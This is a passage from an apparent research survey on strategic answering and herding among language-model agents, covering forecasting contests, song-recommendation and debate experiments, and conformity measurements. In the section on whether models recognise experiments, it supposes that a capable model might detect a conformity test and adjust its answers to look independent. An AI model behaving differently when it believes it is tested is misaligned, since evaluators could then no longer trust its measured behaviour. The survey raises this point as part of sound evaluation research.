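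C = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / (2ν)

With equal precisions this is 0.62, which makes the forecast 3.24%.

| Precision of signal (τ) and shared knowledge (ν) | Weight on signal: honest | Weight on signal: reputation, with a trusting evaluator | Weight on signal: contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 4, ν = 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| τ = 1, ν = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| τ = 1, ν = 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

Competing agents exaggerate most, proportionally, when their own evidence is weak. As that evidence approaches zero, their forecasts become as spread out as their shared belief about growth. Copies of one model that read the same document could be close to this extreme. A contest between them would then produce a range of views based on almost no evidence.

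The two rewards move an agent's answer in opposite directions, but both effects depend on shared knowledge. An evaluator subtracts this knowledge to judge what the agent added, which gives the agent a reason to appear closer to it, while rivals' answers cluster around it, which gives the agent a reason to move further away. Without shared knowledge, all three weights would equal one and every agent would report its signal.

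Marinovic and colleagues combine both rewards in a single objective. With equal precisions, the weight on the signal is 0.62 when only the contest matters. It falls to 0.50, the honest weight, only when reputation makes up exactly a fifth of the objective. When reputation makes up half, the weight is zero and the forecasts contain no private information. They fitted this model to published forecasts of US growth from 1972 to 2004 and estimated a weight of 0.27, where 0.13 would have been honest. The higher weight suggests that forecasters were competing, although overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

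Exaggeration can help a person who averages the answers. As Marinovic and colleagues explain, the average of honest forecasts leans too far towards the shared figure because each forecast already leans that way. In an example with nine agents, the shared figure and each agent's signal have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. The average of the agents' honest forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for contest forecasts and 0.57 for forecasts with reputational shading. A single contest forecast is slightly worse than a single honest one (0.53 against 0.50). The best possible combination of the nine signals would reach 0.10.

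In a chain, earlier forecasts would become part of what everyone knows, which would raise ν. The table suggests that agents would then exaggerate more. But a later agent can also see the forecasts it has to beat.

### The advantage of answering last

Steele and Zidek (1980), in *Optimal Strategies for Second Guessers*, studied contests in which two people estimate an unknown quantity, such as the weight of a guest at a party, and the second hears the first guess before answering. They worked out the best rules for the second guesser, assuming the first guesser answers honestly.

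In the simplest case, the second guesser should go just above or just below the first guess, depending on whether its own estimate is higher or lower. If the first person says 60 kilograms and the second thinks the guest weighs 80, the second should say 60.1. *A Probability Model for Strategic Bidding on The Price is Right* (Kvam, 2018) shows that the first guesser then wins only a quarter of the time, provided that the two estimates are independent and each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The first guesser wins only when both estimates err on the same side and the first is nearer the truth. The estimates err on the same side half the time, and the first is nearer in half of those cases.

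*Success probabilities for second guessers* (Pittenger, 1980) extended this to guesses about a location in space. If guesses scatter symmetrically around the true position, a second guesser who guesses right next to the first guess wins at least three-quarters of the time. For some kinds of scatter, this probability approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

To gain an advantage, the second guesser needn't know more than the first, and may not need to know anything about the subject. In Hwang and Zidek's *Limit theorems for out guesses with mean-guided second guessing* (1982), the second guesser faces a long series of contests and says only "smaller" or "larger" each time, using the average of the first guesser's answers as a guide. An unusually high guess is more likely to be too high, and this alone can give the second guesser a very large advantage.

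The answers from such a contest are misleading. The second guesser's 60.1 looks like agreement with the first guesser's 60, but it shows only that the second guesser thinks the weight is more than 60 kilograms. The two answers average about 60 kilograms, although the guessers' real estimates average 70.

Shared errors reduce the second guesser's advantage. In Kvam's model with normally distributed estimates, the first guesser's chance of winning rises from a quarter to a third when the correlation between the estimates is 0.5, and approaches a half as the correlation approaches one. Going second would therefore help less between two agents built on the same model than between two people with separate sources.

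On the American game show *The Price Is Right*, four contestants guess the price of a product in turn, and the closest guess that doesn't exceed the price wins. Kvam simulated this game with independent estimates. If everyone bid what they thought the product was worth, each contestant would win 23.4% of the time. When all four bid strategically, the first through fourth bidders won 7.5%, 11.6%, 21.6% and 56.9% of the time, respectively. The last contestant's strategy is to bid one dollar more than the highest earlier bid that they think is below the price, or just one dollar if they think every earlier bid is too high.

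Real contestants position their bids against earlier ones less often than they should. In *The Price is Right* (2019), Kvam analysed 903 games from the show's 2000–2001 season. The last bidder won 41% of them, and each of the others won between 16% and 18%. Last bidders bid within ten dollars of a rival, or close to the minimum, in only 60% of games. They would have won nearly 49% by always bidding a dollar more than the highest earlier bid, whatever the product. Kvam suggests that contestants may not want to look ruthless.

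### When most of the guessers win

Offering more rewards can give an agent a reason to agree with the others instead of differing. Suppose all three agents think yes and no are equally likely, and the tenant will reward two of them. Agents with the correct answer come first, and any remaining reward is assigned at random. If all three give the same answer, each has a two in three chance of a reward. An agent that gives a different answer from the other two is rewarded only if it is right, which happens half the time, so it does better to agree. With a single reward, agreeing gives it a one in three chance and differing gives it a one in two chance, so it does better to differ.

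Researchers tested this reversal online with 171 people in eight groups of 21 to 25. In each of 30 rounds, participants guessed whether Jane or Jill would win a bet that was effectively a coin toss. They guessed at the same time, then saw the result and how the group's guesses had split. In four groups, the top 80% of guessers could win 10 points a round; in the other four, the top 20% could win 50.

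If everyone played the game perfectly, the first four groups would end up unanimous and the other four would split evenly. The actual difference was much smaller. On average, 66.1% of a group chose the more popular name when most could win, compared with 60.9% when few could. The gap was 3.4 percentage points in the first ten rounds, which could be due to chance, and 6.9 points in the last ten. In those last rounds, people sided with the previous round's majority 66.2% of the time when most could win and 53.0% when few could.

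These numbers are better evidence that plentiful prizes draw people together than that scarce prizes drive them apart. In a group of 25, random guesses would produce an average majority of 58%, so the people competing for scarce prizes split no more evenly than if they had tossed coins. The experiment also gave nobody private evidence, so it can't show how people would weigh such evidence against the wish to stand out.

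Simultaneous guessing may have hidden some of the effect. When many people leave a majority at once, they create a new one on the other side. In the researchers' simulation of the scarce-prize game, the majority jumped from 67.5% to 77% in the second round before settling at about 59%. Agents that answer in turn avoid this problem because each can see how many have already taken each side.

### What the agents have to know

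An agent has a reason to differentiate only if it knows, or has learned in training, that distinct answers win. The incentive also depends on the number of winners, as the two versions of the Jane and Jill game show, and on how the asker uses the answers. If a tenant reads all three answers and weighs the arguments, there is no contest, and agents that know this gain nothing by giving distinct answers.

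The positions agents take also depend on how the winner is chosen. In forecasting contests, the actual outcome determines the winner. If a judge chooses without learning the truth, the agents compete to be closest to the judge's opinion. On Hotelling's line, two agents would then cluster around the middle of the opinions the judge might hold, regardless of where the truth lay.

Early agents also have to anticipate later ones. A chooses 25 in the three-agent game only because it has worked out how B will respond to C's likely response. If it thought only about B, it would say 50 and almost never win. Kvam also simulated players who each chose the best bid assuming the others would bid honestly, and everyone except the last bidder did disastrously. The last agent only has to read the earlier answers and understand the prize, so the case for differentiation is strongest there. Among human forecasters,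 financial analysts who publish late tend to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their own information, according to a 2004 study by Bernhardt and Kutsoati that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite.

A reader who knows the rules can sometimes undo the distortion. In the growth example, a reader who knows that the shared figure is 2% and the contest weight is 0.62 can work back from a forecast of 3.24% to the signal of 4%, and from there to the honest forecast of 3%. The reader then loses no information to the contest. But the reader has to know how precise the signals are and that the agents are competing. If the agent was honest, the same correction would turn an accurate report of 3.24% into a wrong one of 3%.

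We can't infer an agent's signal from its answer when different signals lead to the same answer. Someone who guesses 60.1 after a guess of 60 could think the guest weighs 65 kilograms or 90. If the agents' readings of the lease are weak enough that C would contradict A and B whatever it read, the tenant learns nothing about the break clause from C's yes.

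## How strongly language models follow earlier answers

A contest gives later agents a reason to answer differently from earlier ones. Without a prize, they no longer have that reason, so the theories of copying should apply if they apply to language models at all. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment tested this on 168,480 agents, none of which gained anything by agreeing, standing out or being right.

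### Thirteen models and 48 songs

The design comes from Music Lab, an online experiment with human listeners that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. They offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs in several parallel markets, which they called worlds. In most worlds, people could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, but in the independent worlds they couldn't. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers could compare how the same songs did in each. Where people saw the counts, early downloads led to more downloads, and even a fairly weak song could become a hit if it got ahead early.

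Hashemi and colleagues built 17 such worlds for each of 13 models. One was the independent world of 1,440 agents, and the other 16 were chains of 720 agents with running counts. Eight of the chains were weak-influence worlds, which listed the titles in random order, and eight were strong-influence worlds, which listed the most recommended songs first. Agents in the chains saw the counts both when choosing four titles and when deciding which to recommend. The researchers generated new songs with an AI tool, so that no model could know their reputation from training, and gave each agent a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres.

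Two measures describe what happened. Both use a song's market share p, its fraction of all the recommendations in a world. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the shares in an influence world with those in the independent world, summing over the 48 songs:

D = Σ p(song) × log[p(song) / p_independent(song)]

D is zero when the two sets of shares match, and it grows as recommendations concentrate on songs that independent agents seldom chose. For example, if independent agents chose all 48 songs equally often and influenced agents spread their recommendations evenly over only 15, D would be log(48/15), or 1.16 using natural logarithms. The 13 models averaged 1.19 under strong influence.

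Unpredictability, U, compares influence worlds with each other. For every song, the researchers took the difference in market share between two worlds, and then averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

U = average of |p_world 1(song) − p_world 2(song)|

A high U means that the most popular songs depend on chance early in the sequence. If the counts always pushed agents towards the same songs, D would be high but U would be low. Under strong influence, U averaged 0.024, so a song's share typically differed by 2.4 percentage points between two worlds. That is more than the 2.1% share each song would have if all were equally popular. The difference between random halves of the independent world was only 0.28 points.

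Every model diverged from its independent baseline under both kinds of influence. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as Music Lab's human participants under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. All 13 models were also less predictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

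The first few agents largely decided the outcome. The table gives two kinds of correlation. The first compares a song's final popularity under influence with its popularity in the independent world. The second compares its popularity among the first 30 agents with its popularity among all later agents. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Population | Match with independent world: weak | Match with independent world: strong | Match with first 30: weak | Match with first 30: strong |
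|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Later agents would partly match the first 30 even without copying, because early and late agents share tastes. But 30 agents can make at most 120 recommendations, a much noisier sample of those tastes than the choices of 1,440 independent agents. If later agents had judged the songs on appeal alone, the first 30 agents' choices should have predicted theirs less accurately than the independent agents' choices did. Instead, the first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence, and for every model under strong influence. Among people, this happened only under strong influence.

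Human cascades also tended to correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of 16 human worlds, the later half matched the independent ranking more closely. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the model worlds, the correlation rose in some and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Adding agents therefore did not reliably correct a bad start within 720 turns, though the experiment can't rule out that a longer sequence would.

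More capable models followed earlier answers less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between divergence and a model's score on a composite test of coding, science and general problem-solving was −0.85. Under weak influence it was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, diverged less than half as far as the others. Most of them also had higher scores, so it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability with 13 models. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model with a low score, diverged more under strong influence than some models that don't reason.

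The agents herded partly because they had to choose which songs to read. An agent that knows only 48 titles and their counts has little else to base its choice on, and a song that nobody opens can't be recommended. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Making the models' choices less random did not reduce divergence, which rose slightly from 1.62 to 1.75 among the eight models without reasoning.

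Comparing the agents with people is less reliable than comparing a model's own worlds with each other. Music Lab's participants listened to songs and downloaded what they liked, while the agents read lyrics and decided what to recommend to others. People also chose how many songs to sample, and in the weak-influence experiment they saw a grid instead of a list. For these reasons, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

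The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When choosing independently, agents already concentrated their recommendations much more than people did, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.19, where zero means all songs are equally popular. From those starting points, inequality rose less among reasoning models than among people. However, people picked from the top of a randomly ordered list more than most models did, so list position may account for some of the human herding under strong influence.

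Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and the agents exchanged no arguments. The experiment shows that early choices can determine what a group of agents recommends. But no song counted as the correct choice, so the experiment can't show how often early choices would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Stubborn in one format, pliable in another

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had language models debate the 1,000 disputes on which the Reddit forum's commenters disagreed most. The main models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from early 2025. A model could blame the person who posted the story, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The models read each other's verdicts and up to two paragraphs of explanation. Their instructions were to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to switch just to reach agreement.

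In synchronous debate, where both models commit to a verdict before reading the other's, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. Claude revised its first verdict in 28.2% of disputes against GPT-4.1 and 34.1% against Gemini. Gemini revised its first verdict in 41.2% of disputes against GPT-4.1 and 33.3% against Claude.

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in round-robin debate. When it and Claude answered without seeing each other's verdicts, they agreed on 66.1% of disputes. When GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round, so reading Claude's verdict turned disagreement into agreement in about a quarter of disputes. When Claude answered second, only 40% of debates ended in one round. Claude therefore agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than without seeing it, the opposite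 of what copying would produce.

To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates. In simplified form, it gives the log-odds that an agent chooses a verdict as a sum:

log-odds = agent's usual preference + pull of the dispute + inertia + conformity × number of earlier agents giving that verdict

Inertia is the agent's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict. The statistical model estimates conformity separately for verdicts from previous rounds and verdicts given earlier in the same round. The term for the dispute keeps the model from counting two agents' similar reactions to the same facts as conformity. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

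| Model | Own previous verdict (inertia) | Each matching verdict in previous rounds | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |

Suppose each model, answering alone, would have a 50% probability of blaming the poster. If an earlier speaker in the round has just blamed the poster, that probability rises to 90% for GPT-4.1 and 84% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Claude. For GPT-4.1, even a starting probability of 20% would rise to 70%.

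The table also explains why GPT-4.1 can keep to its own verdict in one debate format and follow its rival's in the other. In a synchronous debate, it has already given a verdict by the time it reads its rival's. That earlier verdict multiplies the odds that it gives the same one again by 8.31, while the rival's verdict from the previous round multiplies the odds of agreeing by only 1.30. When GPT-4.1 goes second in a round-robin debate, it has not yet given a verdict, and the rival's has a large effect. A developer who tested it in only one format would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

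DeepSeek-V3.2 held on to its own verdicts about as firmly as GPT-4.1 did, but its odds of giving a verdict roughly halved when another agent had already given that verdict in the same round. In round-robin debates among three agents, nearly every dispute ended in consensus, and the speaking order affected which party the agents blamed. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the agents cleared the poster and blamed the other party in over 70% of debates. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

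The odds ratios are less certain than the ranking of the models. Adjusting for other differences between debates lowers GPT-4.1's same-round odds ratio from about 9 to about 6, which is still the highest of the three. Some revisions may also reflect inconsistency in a model's verdicts more than the influence of earlier answers. In synchronous debates, Gemini's opening verdicts matched the verdicts it gave alone, under a different prompt, only about 54% of the time, compared with 85% or more for GPT-4.1. Because these disputes have no established correct answers, a model that follows an earlier verdict may be simply conforming or may be responding to a good argument.

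### When a model gives way

It is easier to see what makes a model follow others when the questions have known answers. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) asked GPT-4o mini multiple-choice questions and then showed it an answer from a supposed peer. They chose that answer based on the probability the model had given each option. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave its second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the option it had thought least likely.

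The model also switched more often when it had been less confident in its own answer. Cho and colleagues call the other factor "perceived confidence" in the peer, but they measured it as the probability the model gave the peer's answer before seeing any peer's response, so it is closer to how plausible that answer already was to the model. On this reading, the result fits cascade theory, in which an agent with weak evidence of its own has more reason to follow others.

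In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 models with freely downloadable weights. They took the questions each model answered correctly alone, then told that model that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched to that answer.

| Questions | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers |
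|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exams) | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts, no options given) | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Models followed their peers most on questions where they had the least to check an answer against. A model can rework a mathematics problem, for example, but it can't derive a date it half remembers. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models conformed more where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.92). Lucky guesses explain some of the switching, because a model has no reason to keep an answer it picked at random. But even when a model had kept its answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers changed it 14.7% of the time on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. In the lease example, an agent that can reread the break clause should be harder to mislead than one recalling a fact about tenancy law.

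The way a program presents earlier answers matters too. Cho and colleagues compared five formats:

- the number of agents behind each answer
- the percentage behind each answer
- a list of the agents behind each answer
- each agent's answer on its own
- each agent's answer with a reason

On factual questions, the model switched answers 30% of the time when it saw reasons and 21% or 22% of the time in the other formats. It tended to side with the majority when it saw counts or percentages, but the number of agents on each side hardly mattered when it saw reasons. The model also switched more often when the program listed disagreeing agents first.

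Instructions had less effect. Telling agents "Please be agreeable" or "Please be stubborn" left the rate at 55% on difficult factual questions, the same as with neither instruction. Cho and colleagues could move it from 36% to 63% by changing the format, the order and the peers' stated education together. Forceful language doesn't necessarily make a peer more persuasive. Hussain and Nielbo found that four wrong peers persuaded models on MMLU 18.6% of the time when they claimed to be certain, and 22.8% when they simply stated their answer. A one-line reason raised the rate to 24.9%.

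All of this could come from an agent that weighs evidence, even badly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports results that are harder to explain that way. The researchers showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers and varied only how they described the peers. Without labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. In one version, the researchers put the model in "Group Blue", a name they gave no meaning. The rate rose to 16.4% when the peers were also in Group Blue and fell to 4.2% when they were in Group Green. Sharing a colour doesn't make a peer more likely to be right, so an agent concerned only with evidence would ignore it.

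Asking the models to reason step by step cut the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group membership. A correct dissenter had less consistent effects. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one correct peer among wrong ones lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a correct dissenter from the same group as the wrong majority made no clear difference.

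### Whether the models recognise the experiment

Psychologists have studied conformity since the 1950s, and language models' training data includes descriptions of their experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that this undermines much research that uses groups of models as stand-ins for people. One of its six rules of experimental design is that agents should not know what the experiment is about. The paper reviews 576 simulations and tests whether six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, can identify the purpose from the instructions. The models did so correctly in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% of cases when the subject was conformity or peer influence. A model that recognises a conformity experiment might conform because its training data describes people doing so.

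The same researchers reran the experiment of Cho and colleagues with GPT-4o mini. The model talked with other agents that favoured B and had to work out their opinion from the conversation, whereas in the original version it read a statement such as "10 other agents chose B". The odds that it changed its answer were 1.54 times as high in the original version as in the discussion, so if 30% of answers had changed in the original, about 22% would have changed in the discussion. The effect shrank overall, and *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that it vanished in some configurations.

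A model that has to infer its peers' opinions gets a weaker signal than one that reads a clear count, and this alone could make it switch less. The rerun therefore doesn't show that recognising the experiment caused the original result. Conformity can also be strong in more natural discussion. GPT-4.1's odds ratio of 9.20 comes from debates in which agents wrote out their arguments, although the instructions told the models that they were in a debate.

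Most of the objection doesn't apply to the song experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* limits its criticism to claims about human society and exempts studies of how groups of machines behave. It also objects to experiments in which researchers invent a majority and present it to a single agent. In the song worlds, the agents' own choices produced the counts, and this kind of indirect influence qualifies as real interaction under the six rules. The agents also had varied personas, and the researchers compared them with human data.

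The remaining concern is that the models may have recognised the experiment, because Music Lab is a famous study and the prompts closely resemble it. If models herded because they recognised the study and reproduced its result, the most capable models should have herded most, since they are best at recognising experiments, but they herded least. However, a capable model might also recognise the test and adjust its answers to look independent. In that case, the test itself would partly explain why better models herded less, and the same models might follow others more in ordinary work. Asking the models to state the purpose of the song task, and repeating the task in a less familiar setting, would help to settle this.

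### Newer and more capable models

Experiments on herding tend to test older models than the ones people use. Cho and colleagues tested only the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that newer releases with reasoning have already made the models they tested outdated. The song experiment includes more recent models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The newer models in the PIMMUR review only had to identify experiments, not take part in them.

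Comparisons between models mostly suggest that more capable models follow earlier answers less. In Hussain and Nielbo's pool of models, those with higher MMLU accuracy conformed less (a correlation of −0.64), while size made no difference. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues the opposite. It reports that small models in a chain agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, whereas models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none.

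Those figures are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because instances of one model share many errors even when they can't see each other's answers. Model size is also a poor measure of ability, as Hussain and Nielbo's results show. The song experiment is a better guide to copying because it includes a comparison with answers given independently.

More capable models still herd, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest capability score in the song experiment, yet under strong influence the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the independent world did (0.86 against 0.78). A group's behaviour also does not necessarily improve in step with that of its members. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* presents a mathematical model in which a group settles into a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on the agents' initial bias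 and the randomness of their answers. A small increase in conformity has little effect below the threshold, but can change the outcome for the whole group near it. Experiments with debating agents were consistent with this model.

The same work found that mixing different kinds of agents made such a shift more gradual and biased consensus less likely. Every song world used copies of one model, so a mixed group might herd less than those groups did. Soffer and colleagues' results partly support this. Models adopted a wrong answer 6.9% of the time when its supporters were labeled as another model family, compared with 16.4% when they were labeled as the model's own.

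## Whether later agents learn or merely go along

Most experiments on conformity show a model a wrong answer and count how often the model adopts it. This measures the harm from listening to others, but an agent that ignores them also misses their corrections. For example, if B quotes the break clause in the lease, C can check it and give a better answer than it would have alone.

### The case for learning

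Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in 2023 as a way to improve answers through this kind of reading. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the procedure as a synchronous debate in which the prompt presents the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and the majority answer in the last round wins. Early studies reported better results in arithmetic and strategic reasoning.

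People learn from one another in groups, up to a point. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 group chats about a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Participants first worked alone, then discussed the puzzle in groups of about three. Their average score rose from 0.59 to 0.71 out of 1. However, 48% of groups finished below their best member's initial score, and only 18% finished above it. Groups of language models showed the same pattern.

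People have more chances to learn in a chat than in a chain, because they can question each other and return to a point. Agranov and colleagues' urn experiment is closer to a chain, and people in it also guessed better when they could see earlier guesses.

Some of the clearest evidence that language models learn from each other comes from Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*. They put two copies of a small model, Qwen-7B, in a debate with one stronger model and compared the result with a debate among three copies of Qwen-7B. On hard mathematics problems, Gemma-3-12B was 9.1 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. After one exchange with it, Qwen's accuracy had risen 7.9 points more than it did among copies. GPT-OSS-120B was 21.5 points more accurate than Qwen, and the gain was 16.9 points. Across nine other pairings, a simple formula fitted the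 gains closely:

gain ≈ 1.09 × (peer's advantage in accuracy) × (share of wrong agents that a correct peer puts right)

The fit is close partly by construction. If the peer gets right nearly everything the other agents do, its advantage is the share of questions that it gets right and they get wrong. But the formula also predicted the gain from GPT-OSS fairly well (15.1 points) before Nilayam and colleagues had used that pairing to fit it.

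Qwen also seemed to judge what it read. When it was wrong and GPT-OSS was right, it switched to the right answer 60% of the time. When the researchers instructed GPT-OSS to defend a wrong answer, only 6% of the Qwen agents that had started out right ended up wrong after the first exchange. Both results are consistent with Qwen checking the mathematics. But part of the difference between the two rates arises because Qwen starts out right mostly on problems it finds easy, where the other copy of Qwen will often agree with it. Qwen's resistance also weakened over repeated exchanges. After four rounds with the misleading peer, its accuracy was 6.2 points lower than in a debate among copies of itself.

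These agents learned from a better-informed peer, which falls short of combining what several agents know. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could make the comparison, the group's majority answer was never more accurate than the stronger model's own best round. Yet picking the right answer whenever any member had it would have added 4.7 to 23 points.

A weaker peer helped little. On questions that require several facts, Gemma accepted 62.5% of Qwen's corrections, but Qwen's answers also led it to abandon right answers, for a net gain of 1.2 points. This agrees with a mathematical model by Choi and colleagues, which Nilayam and colleagues build on. In that model, debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged unless agents are biased towards correct answers when they update.

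### Second thoughts without any peers

An agent may change its answer in a debate simply because someone asked it again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, designed an experiment to separate this from the influence of other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older model, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 of the questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate runs, all starting from its first answer. It reconsidered alone in one run, read the other agents' answers in another, and read both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

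This gave 5,200 cases, each with one agent and one question. Agents changed their answer in 37% of cases when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they read answers without the reasoning, and 51% when they read the reasoning too. Hao and colleagues then sorted the cases by what it took to change the agent's answer.

| What it took | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
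|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Reading a peer's answer | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading a peer's reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the cases with a change in at least one run, 55% are in the first row, 27% in the second and 14% in the third. The second and third rows include only agents that moved to an answer a peer had given. Another 143 cases fit none of the rows, and in 1,687 the agent never changed its answer. An experimenter who had run only the debate would have attributed many changes to the other agents, even though the agent also made those changes alone.

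The third row contains slightly fewer corrections than errors, whereas it should contain far more if agents learned mainly from arguments. However, the agents in this row are not typical, because they kept their answers in the other two runs. Among all agents, accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone, 44.5% after reading answers and 45.9% after reading the reasoning.

This improvement didn't make the group's majority vote more accurate. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, and it used 57% more text.

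The gains were small partly because agents often had nobody to learn from. Of the agents that started out wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared harmful and helpful changes only where each was possible, and adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. After reading bare answers, agents adopted a correct one 33% of the time and abandoned a correct one for a peer's wrong answer 24% of the time. When they also read their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. GPT-4o therefore had some ability to tell good answers from bad, but reading the arguments didn't improve it, since both kinds of change became more likely by about the same amount.

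A further test by Hao and colleagues suggests why. They selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had a single peer give a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons, 78% when the peer added text that sounded like reasoning but solved nothing, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible wrong argument about the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, adopted the bare answer 20% of the time and the answer with empty text only 12% of the time, so it may have counted the lack of a real argument against the peer. A plausible wrong argument still raised its rate to 37%. Because the researchers chose the cases for GPT-4o's weaknesses, the gap between the models is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

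In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model revise their answers over three rounds. In some teams, the agents debated by reading each other's reasoning. In the control teams, they revised alone or read reasoning about unrelated problems. On difficult arithmetic, a single attempt by Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time. Accuracy rose to 59% with debate, 61% with revising alone, and 63% with reading about unrelated problems. The agents clearly didn't need each other's arguments to improve, although the unrelated texts may have contained useful arithmetic.

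Debate made the agents agree more. On hard science, logic and accounting questions, 90% of the Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer after debating, compared with 82% after revising alone. The debating teams were right 61% of the time, compared with 67% for teams whose agents revised alone.

### Corrections gained and right answers lost

Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from stronger and weaker models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. It lowered accuracy in every group on common-sense questions but raised it in six of the ten on school mathematics. The largest fall, from 40% to 28%, was on a broad knowledge test in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents. The largest gain, from 58% to 63%, was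 on the same test in a group with one agent of each kind. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each run used only 100 questions.

Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They gave up right answers most often when no other agent shared them. Wynn and colleagues also told agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the loss of right answers.

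When real agents debate, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from agents following wrong answers too readily and how much from a shortage of right ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) controlled the mix of right and wrong answers by writing the peers' answers themselves. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, saw answers without explanations from six invented peers, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

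When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned a right answer 62.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% in the baseline. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected a wrong one 51.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% in the baseline. Unanimous peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points and the rate of helpful changes by 19.

The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because the right answer already had the most support in the baseline, which kept harmful changes low there and left less room for helpful ones to rise. Without the baseline, the gap is between 62.9% and 51.5%. Qu and colleagues give two further reasons for the gap. A question the model first got wrong is probably harder for it, and a bare answer doesn't help it understand the question. The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers over 95%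 of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18% of its right answers and corrected only 5% of its wrong ones.

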